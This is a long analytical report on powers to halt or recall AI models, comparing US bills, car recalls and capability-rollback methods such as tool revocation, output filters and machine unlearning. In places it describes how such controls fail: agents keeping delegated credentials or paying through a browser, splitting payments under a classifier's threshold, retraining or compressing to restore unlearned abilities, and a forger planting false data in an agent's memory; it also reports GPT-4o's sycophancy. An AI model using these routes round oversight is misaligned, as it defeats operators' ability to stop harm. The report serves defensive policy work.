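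The bills differ in whether they would reach an ordinary commercial agent. If the invoice agent described earlier paid forgers at all 10,000 firms, each firm would have to lose an average of $100,000 before the damage reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. Even then, the bill might not apply. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists what it covers: help with certain weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight. An agent deceived by a forger would not fit any of these well.

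An average loss of $10,000 would meet the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, and only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A smaller developer could keep a system with the same fault in service without being subject to either power.

Both bills mainly concern models that a company still controls. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model, but it probably would not bind a firm that independently runs a downloaded copy. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer a system through a hosted or similar service.

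#### Appeals and the way back

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. Until then, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. A 19-day suspension, like the one in June, could therefore end before anyone outside the Commerce Department had ruled on it. Applying to have the order rescinded would be quicker, because the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

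The developer would still be better off than Anthropic was. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies a faster but more limited way to contest an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

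The FRONTIER Act is also clearer about how a model returns to service. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the danger passed. In June, the government's letter did not explain the problem, so Anthropic had to find out from officials what to fix. The AI Kill Switch Act does not set similar conditions for a model's return. Neither bill would compensate customers if an order turned out to be a mistake.

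#### Who would use the power

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, identifies a practical weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Only licensed auditors would have to tell the Secretary about a dangerous model, and only very large developers, about five companies, would have to hire them. Smaller developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. The Secretary would not have to act in either case, and the bill provides neither investigative powers nor money. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, Homeland Security could issue subpoenas and would have to verify that a company had carried out an order.

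The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from another improvised order on those grounds, but it would also prevent other departments from acting if the Commerce Department hesitated. An order based on a different national-security concern might still be lawful.

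### Anthropic's October draft and its critics

The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a model and defend its decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft differs mainly in that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court first.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended this approach in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He also wanted the court to move quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the standard should not be so high that nobody could ever use the power. Anthropic had good reason to worry about arbitrary orders after its experience in June.

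The critics thought the draft went too far the other way. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public (C in the earlier rule). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use (H). The omission is less one-sided than it sounds, because a court could reach that question only in a case involving an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses. Still, the text would not help a judge weigh a certain loss to customers against an uncertain catastrophe.

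The evidence would come largely from evaluators whom the developers pay. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This matters for recall because, as Mowshowitz argues, the evaluators would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

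The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim shares most of these objections but considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

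Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety. He argues that most dangers at work are limited, while a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. He says this already happened with Fable 5, but in a way that he thinks damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

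His argument is strong for a model like Fable 5 in its first week, because customers lose little while the parties argue and a slow court could make the power useless. It is weaker for an agent that businesses already rely on, since even a short mistaken block could stop thousands of firms from paying their suppliers. For such an agent, a hearing before the order makes more sense, unless the possible harm is irreversible or the developer can move customers to a safe earlier version.

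It is also unclear whether Anthropic's draft would prevent a repeat of what happened in June 2026. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Cimino maintained that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. If he is right, officials who expected to lose in court could use export controls again.

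Anthropic promised to rewrite the sections on state law. In December 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that those sections were too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

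The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. If it and the AI Kill Switch Act don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

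## What product recalls achieve, from airbags to driver assistance

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because it hosted the model. A carmaker with a faulty part has to find each car and persuade its owner to bring it in. US regulators publish figures on how often that succeeds, which are a rough guide to fixing other faulty products already in people's hands. Tesla's and Waymo's recalls of driving software show whether a fix that reaches nearly every car makes those cars safe.

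### How a car recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, does not approve cars before they go on sale. It relies on recalls to deal with defects that come to light later. A typical recall has five steps:

1. The manufacturer or NHTSA finds a defect, for instance through crash reports or complaints. NHTSA can order a recall or encourage the manufacturer to start one.
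2. The manufacturer works out which cars have the defect, using production dates or software versions, and files a report on the defect and the planned remedy.
3. It notifies the owners.
4. It repairs the cars free of charge.
5. It tells NHTSA every quarter how many cars it has fixed.

NHTSA oversees each stage. If it later doubts that the remedy works, it can open a "recall query", an investigation of the recall itself.

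### Completion rates and the Takata airbags

Many owners never get the repair. NHTSA found that 60% of the vehicles major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall, about 15 months in. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) gives a combined rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014. The two figures may not use the same cut-off, and NHTSA says average rates have improved, so the lower figure for the later period does not show that recalls got worse.

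Older cars are much less likely to be repaired after a recall. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, puts the average completion rate at 83% for newer cars and 44% for cars five to ten years old, with a lower rate for older ones. An older car is more likely to have changed hands, so the recall letter may go to a previous owner. The current owner may also have stopped using the dealer who would do the repair.

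Congress asked NHTSA to study how recall notices could reach more owners, be easier to understand and give them a reason to complete the repair. NHTSA uses a statistical model to identify high-risk recalls with low completion rates, so that it can work on them with the manufacturers (NHTSA, 2025).

Cars are unusually easy to trace because their owners have to register them. A company that makes kettles seldom knows who bought them, so it must rely on shops and publicity to reach most of its customers. Recalls of unregistered products, including downloaded model weights, are therefore probably less effective than car recalls.

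The recall of airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, shows how long the process can take. The chemical that inflates these airbags can deteriorate after years of heat and humidity. The metal inflator may then burst in a crash and throw fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA ordered the recall in 2015, but nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags were still in use by July 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

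Each repair required a new part and a visit to a mechanic. Delay made the problem worse because the airbags become more dangerous as they age, while owners become less likely to have them replaced. A carmaker that can update software over the internet avoids most of these difficulties.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating the system in 2021 after 11 reports that Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024).

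After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, almost all those it had sold in the United States. The company said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", meaning they might not keep drivers supervising the car. The recall is therefore a close precedent for adding human oversight to AI agents already in use.

Tesla's remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes in a letter to the company:

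| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that the steering function has switched off while cruise control stays on | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this option on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident switches off both functions, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could change the setting even while driving |
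| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use Autopilot there |
| Drivers look away just after starting Autopilot | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity of this monitoring |
| Drivers stop paying attention | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Applies only after repeated lapses |
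| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7%, had received it in the first reported quarter of 2024. By the fifth quarterly report, 98.4% had received it, compared with 60% at the same stage for the recalls of 2014 to 2018. By the end of 2025 the share was 98.8%, leaving 23,728 cars without the update. Another Tesla recall, for software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% of 1.85 million cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

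#### Why NHTSA reopened the case

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024 to examine whether the Autopilot remedy was adequate. The agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object ahead. Six involved a loss of grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode the steering. All three kinds had appeared in the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the record that opened the query, lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

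The number of crashes alone doesn't show whether the update worked. Suppose Autopilot had been involved in 40 crashes over a billion miles before the update and 20 over the next billion. The crash rate would have halved. But if those 20 crashes had happened over 500 million miles, the rate would not have changed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update.

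A preliminary test at NHTSA's research centre gave more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in how the sequence of driver warnings began. The test doesn't show how well the new warnings work when the camera has a clear view. But a driver who wants to avoid supervision has a reason to cover the camera, so the remedy was weak in a case where it mattered.

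The optional setting has a similar problem. Tesla introduced it because drivers were confused about whether the car was still steering, but a confused driver may not know that the setting exists. The completion figures do not include how many people turned it on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that number and asked why the setting was off by default.

Tesla had also released two safety updates outside the recall, one meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Both addressed conditions that NHTSA had raised with the company before the recall. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall, since updates released outside one don't carry the same reporting duties.

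Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Missy Cummings of George Mason University made a criticism that applies even to better-designed systems. Her research suggests that drivers tend to stop concentrating once a car steers itself, even if they keep looking at the road. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but it can't make the driver think about the traffic. A firm that requires an employee to approve every payment an agent proposes may have the same problem, because the employee can click "approve" without reading the invoice.

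Axios reported the opening of the inquiry in *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall*, and Tesla did not immediately respond to its questions. Tesla still has a reasonable defense. It delivered the update far faster than most recalls deliver repairs, and it kept improving the software afterwards. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed. A forced change to familiar controls might also have confused some drivers. But these points do not explain the result of the camera test.

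In late 2026, it was unclear whether NHTSA had reached a conclusion about Tesla's remedy. Safety experts told Krisher that if the agency finds the remedy inadequate, it could seek further changes, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force the company to disable Autopilot until it is fixed.

NHTSA did close a different Tesla inquiry in June 2026, into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars, which Tesla had addressed with a remote update, Quartz (2026) reported. A steering fault is easier to repair remotely than the Autopilot problem because the Autopilot update had to change how drivers behave as well as how the car behaves.

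### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all the cars covered by its recent recalls, so it does not have to trace buyers or persuade them to install a fix. Its recalls should be among the most successful if control of the whole fleet is enough to fix a fault.

#### School buses

The first problem came from a software update in August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and identified the cause in October. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that a corrected version had reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall in December, after it had finished the repair.

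Waymo's recall had a completion rate of 100%, but NHTSA still opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's cars in November 2026. It did so because most of the school bus violations it was reviewing had happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta schools had recorded another six.

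Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That may mean later changes worked. But citations cover only violations that someone saw and penalised, so NHTSA has good reason to look at the cars' own records as well.

#### Flooded roads and freeways

Waymo has been more successful when it has kept its cars away from a danger. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped all 3,791 affected cars from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. It did this with weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to describe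 the repair in an amended report.

Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving after each of two groups of incidents. In April, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo then developed software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave more weight to avoiding them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), freeway trips began to resume on 25 June and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

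The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered a closed construction area on 9 November. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic.

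California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country. On 19 November, it filed a recall of all 4,488 cars in its self-driving fleet over the closed lanes. It filed a second recall for cars that did not respond properly when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished that repair, which followed a collision that happened after something briefly hid an officer from a car. It had no permanent repair for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

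Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reports Waymo's claim that its cars crash far less often than comparable human drivers. If that is right, taking the whole fleet off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead. A freeway ban avoids most of that risk, and it protects freeway construction workers even if Waymo doesn't know exactly why its cars enter closed lanes.

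Neither the June software nor the update on 6 November removed the hazard. The June software may still have had some effect, but Waymo's fleet had grown, so a fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven before and after the change.

### Why a delivered update may not remove the hazard

A recall's completion rate is the share of units that receive the remedy. How much harm the recall prevents also depends on how well the remedy works. If the completion rate is c and the remedy prevents a share e of the harm that repaired units would otherwise cause, the recall prevents about c × e of the total harm, assuming that repaired and unrepaired units were equally dangerous before the repairs.

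Suppose an update reaches 98.8% of cars but prevents only 30% of the harm in each one (e = 0.3). It then prevents about 30% of the total harm. A physical repair that reaches 60% of cars and removes the fault completely prevents 60%. The 30% is invented, because nobody has published a reliable value of e for the Autopilot update. An update can also increase harm, making e negative, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

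Regulators usually know c much better than e. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked whether the company had predicted how many crashes the new one-pull setting would prevent, and how. The same question would be useful in a recall of an AI agent. If a developer has to publish its prediction before releasing a fix, others can later check whether the prediction was right.

Testing is easier for some agents than for cars. The developer of the hypothetical invoice agent could run the old and corrected versions on the same thousand forged invoices and count how many each pays. That would give a rough value of e within a day. The result would be too optimistic if real forgers adapted to the fix, or if the test used only the kind of forgery that had exposed the weakness.

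### The 1,000 firms that run their own copies

Of the 10,000 firms using the invoice agent, 1,000 downloaded the model and run it themselves. If they installed the corrected weights at the rate NHTSA found for cars, 400 would still have the faulty version after about 15 months. At the 67% rate for earlier car recalls, 330 would still have it. At Tesla's 98.8% rate, only 12 would, but Tesla could send the update directly to its customers' cars.

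These numbers are illustrative, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 400. Installing new weights doesn't require a visit to a garage, and a firm that hears about forged invoices has a strong reason to act. But the developer may not know whom to warn, and firms that have retrained their copies would have to retrain the new version too.

The final completion rate also leaves out the harm done during the recall. If firms install the fix at a steady pace, an average of 700 are still exposed during those 15 months. That is 10,500 firm-months of exposure, compared with 15,000 if nobody had installed it, so the recall has avoided only 30% of the exposure by the time its completion rate reaches 60%. It would have avoided 60% if the same 600 firms had installed the fix on the first day.

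An imperfect fix leaves some risk even at the firms that install it. If the corrected weights stop 80% of the forgeries that would otherwise succeed, the 600 updated firms together carry as much risk as 120 firms without the fix. With the 400 that never installed it, the total risk equals that of 520 firms without the fix.

The developer of an open-weight model would also struggle to find out how many firms had yet to install the corrected version. Tesla can report to NHTSA how many cars have its corrected software because it knows which cars it made and what software each one runs. The model's developer can count downloads, but one firm may download the corrected version several times and another may download it and never install it. Unless the firms report back, the developer cannot tell when the recall is complete.

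## Capability rollback: restricting an agent without removing it

A recall of the invoice agent would stop it paying forgers, but it would also stop it matching invoices to orders, which it does correctly. Capability rollback keeps the useful part in service. People use the word "rollback" for three different operations:

- Version reversal puts an earlier version of the model or agent back into service.
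- Ability removal takes away something that the current version can do.
- Undoing reverses the effects of actions that the agent has already taken.

A firm may need more than one of these, since restoring last month's model does not return money already paid to a forger.

### Five kinds of restriction

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues introduced the idea of preparing a range of partial restrictions for AI models, adapting it from how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The table applies their five kinds of restriction to the invoice agent.

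| Restriction | Examples in the framework | Possible use on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block certain users, or admit only an approved list | Suspend accounts that forgers have taken over |
| On frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Allow each firm 20 payments a day |
| On features | Filter outputs, limit autonomy, remove a dangerous ability | Block payments to recently changed accounts |
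| On uses | Ban high-stakes uses, limit access to tools | Let the agent match invoices but not pay them |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it | Switch the agent off for every hosted firm |

Developers can combine these restrictions and exempt some customers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of requests users can make per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent. Some people use such agents to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services.

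Under the framework, developers should decide in advance what would trigger each restriction, who may order it and what customers will use instead. They should also reserve the right in their contracts to restrict the model. The framework does not cover open-weight models.

OpenAI was already using some of these restrictions in 2023, when it blocked access from Italy and from particular internet addresses. Developers have since used others, though they may not have taken them from the paper. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 and limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o.

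### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model had become too eager to please, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) late that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

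OpenAI took longer to recognise the fault than to make the first repair. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later concluded that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User approval therefore probably helped cause the fault and also made the trial look successful.

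Reverting to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the fault. If every version of the invoice agent accepts forged bank details, the developer has nothing safe to restore. An old version may also lack later security fixes.

Restoring an agent's old model leaves its other layers, such as its memory, unchanged. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. Suppose a forger persuades the new version of the invoice agent to store a false account number in its memory. If the developer restores only the old model, that model will read the same false number and may pay the forger's account. To reverse an update reliably, the developer needs saved copies of all the layers that are known to work together.

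### Taking away tools and credentials

The firm can quickly take away the invoice agent's payment tool without the developer's help, and it can easily check that the tool is gone.

As noted earlier, sub-agents may keep their own credentials after the main agent loses its login. As a possible remedy, Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that every permission should expire and that an agent should never be able to pass on more than it holds. For example, a main agent that may pay up to €5,000 for the next hour could let a sub-agent pay up to €1,000 for ten minutes, but could not let it pay €10,000 or keep the permission for two hours.

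Expiry matters because Tallam's design checks the permissions that the main agent held when it delegated the work, so taking a permission from the main agent later would not by itself take it from the sub-agent. But if the firm stops renewing permissions, they all run out. An agent that makes one payment a minute could then make up to 60 more with a one-hour permission, but only five with a five-minute one. In Tallam's test of the software that checks permissions, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so frequent checks need not slow an agent down. He has not yet tested a complete system with a working agent.

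The agent may also have another way to do the same thing. If it loses its payment tool but keeps a web browser and a saved password, it may be able to pay through the bank's website. To be sure payments have stopped, the firm has to block them at the bank as well.

### Filtering outputs

An output classifier checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that look dangerous, so the agent can still use the same tool for other actions. For the invoice agent, the classifier could hold payments to new accounts when the invoice also has an unusual layout or email address.

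The classifier's threshold is difficult to set. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a week, ten of them forged, and the classifier catches 90% of the forgeries but also holds 2% of the genuine invoices. It holds nine forgeries and about 200 genuine invoices. Someone has to check them all, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who see too many false alarms begin to treat every alert as a false alarm. If a less sensitive setting catches only six forgeries but holds 20 genuine invoices, staff may check those properly. Whether that is better depends on how many of the nine forgeries staff would have approved by mistake at the more sensitive setting.

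Attackers can also split a harmful action into steps that look harmless by themselves. A forger who knows that the classifier examines payments above €5,000 could send ten invoices for €4,900 each. The classifier would need to examine payments together, perhaps over several weeks, to detect the pattern.

### Machine unlearning

Withdrawing a tool or filtering outputs leaves the ability in the model. Machine unlearning tries to remove it by changing the model's weights. The strictest standard is that the model should behave as though its developer had never trained it on the unwanted data. Retraining a large model without that data can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

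Most methods adjust the weights to make a total score as low as possible. In simplified form, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give it as:

J = λ₁F + λ₂R + γD

F is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge. R is high if the model does badly at everything else, and D measures how far the model has moved from the original. Developers weight these terms by choosing λ₁, λ₂ and γ. Raising λ₁ removes more of the unwanted knowledge but risks damaging other abilities. A low F may mean only that the model no longer gives the answer in the form the developer measured.

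The ToolDelete method comes close to what an operator might want for an agent. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that used it to remove a small model's skill with 20% of the tools it had been trained to use. The model's score on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, which suggests that some skill remained. Its score on the remaining tools hardly changed (73.1 to 73.3), and its general performance fell slightly, from 24.1 to 23.1.

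#### Whether removed knowledge returns

Standard tests can make unlearning look more complete than it is. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared five methods for removing hazardous knowledge from two open-weight models. Methods that looked almost equally good on direct questions could differ greatly when the researchers tried harder to extract the answers. The models also lost much harmless knowledge of closely related subjects, often while their scores on general tests changed only slightly.

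Further training can bring removed knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which retraining recovered over 88% of the removed knowledge. Even training on an unrelated, harmless task can partly reverse unlearning. A firm that retrains its downloaded copy of a model to handle invoices could restore a removed ability by accident.

Compression is another risk. People often store a model's weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper machines. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are compressed to four bits each. The paper proposes a better method but does not present it as a complete solution.

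Developers also have to decide what to remove. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha (2026) tested unlearning methods on requests to stop a model reproducing a particular text when nobody knows which training documents taught it to do so. When Jha chose the examples for unlearning by searching for related passages, the methods did not remove the target selectively. Using the target text itself nearly eliminated the unwanted passages, but also suppressed others that nobody had asked to remove. The ability to pay invoices would be even harder to isolate, because it draws on reading, arithmetic and general tool use that the agent needs for other work.

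An agent's stored notes need separate treatment. Xu and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers planted test facts in an agent's conversation history and later deleted the original entries. In the worst case, the researchers could still extract about a fifth of the facts, because summaries written before the deletion had kept them. Rewriting the summaries halved the leakage, and deleting both the entries and the summaries reduced it to zero in these tests.

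Unlearning would be most useful on downloaded copies of a model, because their holders can discard any other safeguard. It is also least reliable there, because the holders can retrain the model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which presents a new unlearning method, recommends combining such methods with carefully selecting training data and controlling access.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can order a developer to delete a whole model if the developer cannot show that the influence of certain data is gone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered deletion where companies misused personal data. In 2019 it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from consumers' information, according to the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

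The best-documented case is Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built from users' uploads. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company had 90 days to destroy the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. The FTC included similar requirements in three more settlements over the next two years.

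Deletion can hurt a company more than a fine because the company loses the product it built with the data. Experts told CyberScoop that this makes the orders effective. But these orders address how a company obtained its data. If an invoice agent trained on lawful data paid thousands of forgers, the FTC would not have this reason to order its deletion.

Deletion can also come late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, which trained facial-recognition models on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had deleted any such models in April 2026, after OkCupid settled with the FTC. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the company did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If customers had used the models for years, deleting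 them would not have reversed the resulting identifications.

The FTC may now use the power less. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its earlier investigations and orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. Krawiec, a lawyer at Skadden, reports that the FTC set aside an order against the AI company Rytr in December 2025.

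### Undoing what an agent has done

Operators can save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, and return to one after a fault. This restores the agent's own records but does not undo changes the agent made to other systems. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of those changes.

Restoring a checkpoint, like interrupting an agent, can lead to duplicate payments. If the firm restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the invoice agent has no record of Tuesday's payments and may make them again. The firm can prevent this by keeping a list of completed payments in a separate system, which the agent must check before making each new payment.

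For effects outside the agent, software engineers use compensating transactions, new actions that counteract earlier ones. In a design called a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), they divide a long task into small steps and give each step a compensating action. If step four fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. The table shows how this would work for the invoice agent.

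| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted a payment | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Changed a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details | Payments made before the correction |
| Paid a forger | Ask the bank to reclaim the money | The whole loss, if the forger has moved the money |
| Emailed a supplier's contract to a forger | Ask the recipient to delete it | The forger's knowledge of its contents |

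A payment can sometimes be reclaimed, but a forger who has seen a contract will still know what it says. Xu and colleagues note that compensation can correct records without undoing a disclosure. An agent's access to confidential documents therefore needs stronger checks beforehand than its ability to draft payments.

Some newer systems plan compensation for AI agents automatically. SagaLLM, for example, prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM can make mistakes in these actions too, because it relies on a language model to work out their details. If it reclaimed money from the wrong supplier, that error would also need to be corrected. For payments, it would be safer for programmers to write the compensating action in advance and have it take the account number and amount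 from the bank's record.

The firm also needs to know which actions to undo. Suppose a note in the agent's memory contained a false account number, and the agent used it for 12 payments. If the agent recorded which note it relied on for each payment, the firm could find all 12 at once. Otherwise, staff might have to check every payment made since the note appeared.

Few published systems offer capability rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found only 27 with any kind of rollback, including the easier task of reversing a stored fact. Even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments.

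A delay can make an action easier to undo. If the invoice agent schedules payments for the following day, the firm can cancel a forged one before any money leaves its account. If forgeries would cost the firm €100,000 a year and staff notice half of them within a day, the delay would save €50,000 a year, but the firm would pay every supplier one day later.

### Whether users can restore a removed ability

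The main objection to capability rollback is that people can restore what the developer has removed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that outside tools and new ways of running a model can extend its abilities after release. A firm that loses the invoice agent's payment function could connect the agent to another payment service. In one of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's developer cannot fix the filters fast enough and withdraws the model completely.

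The strength of this objection depends largely on what the agent's user wants. A firm does not want its agent to pay forgers, so it has little reason to remove a filter that stops only forged invoices. If the filter also delays many genuine payments, the firm has a reason to bypass it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will try to bypass even a very precise restriction.

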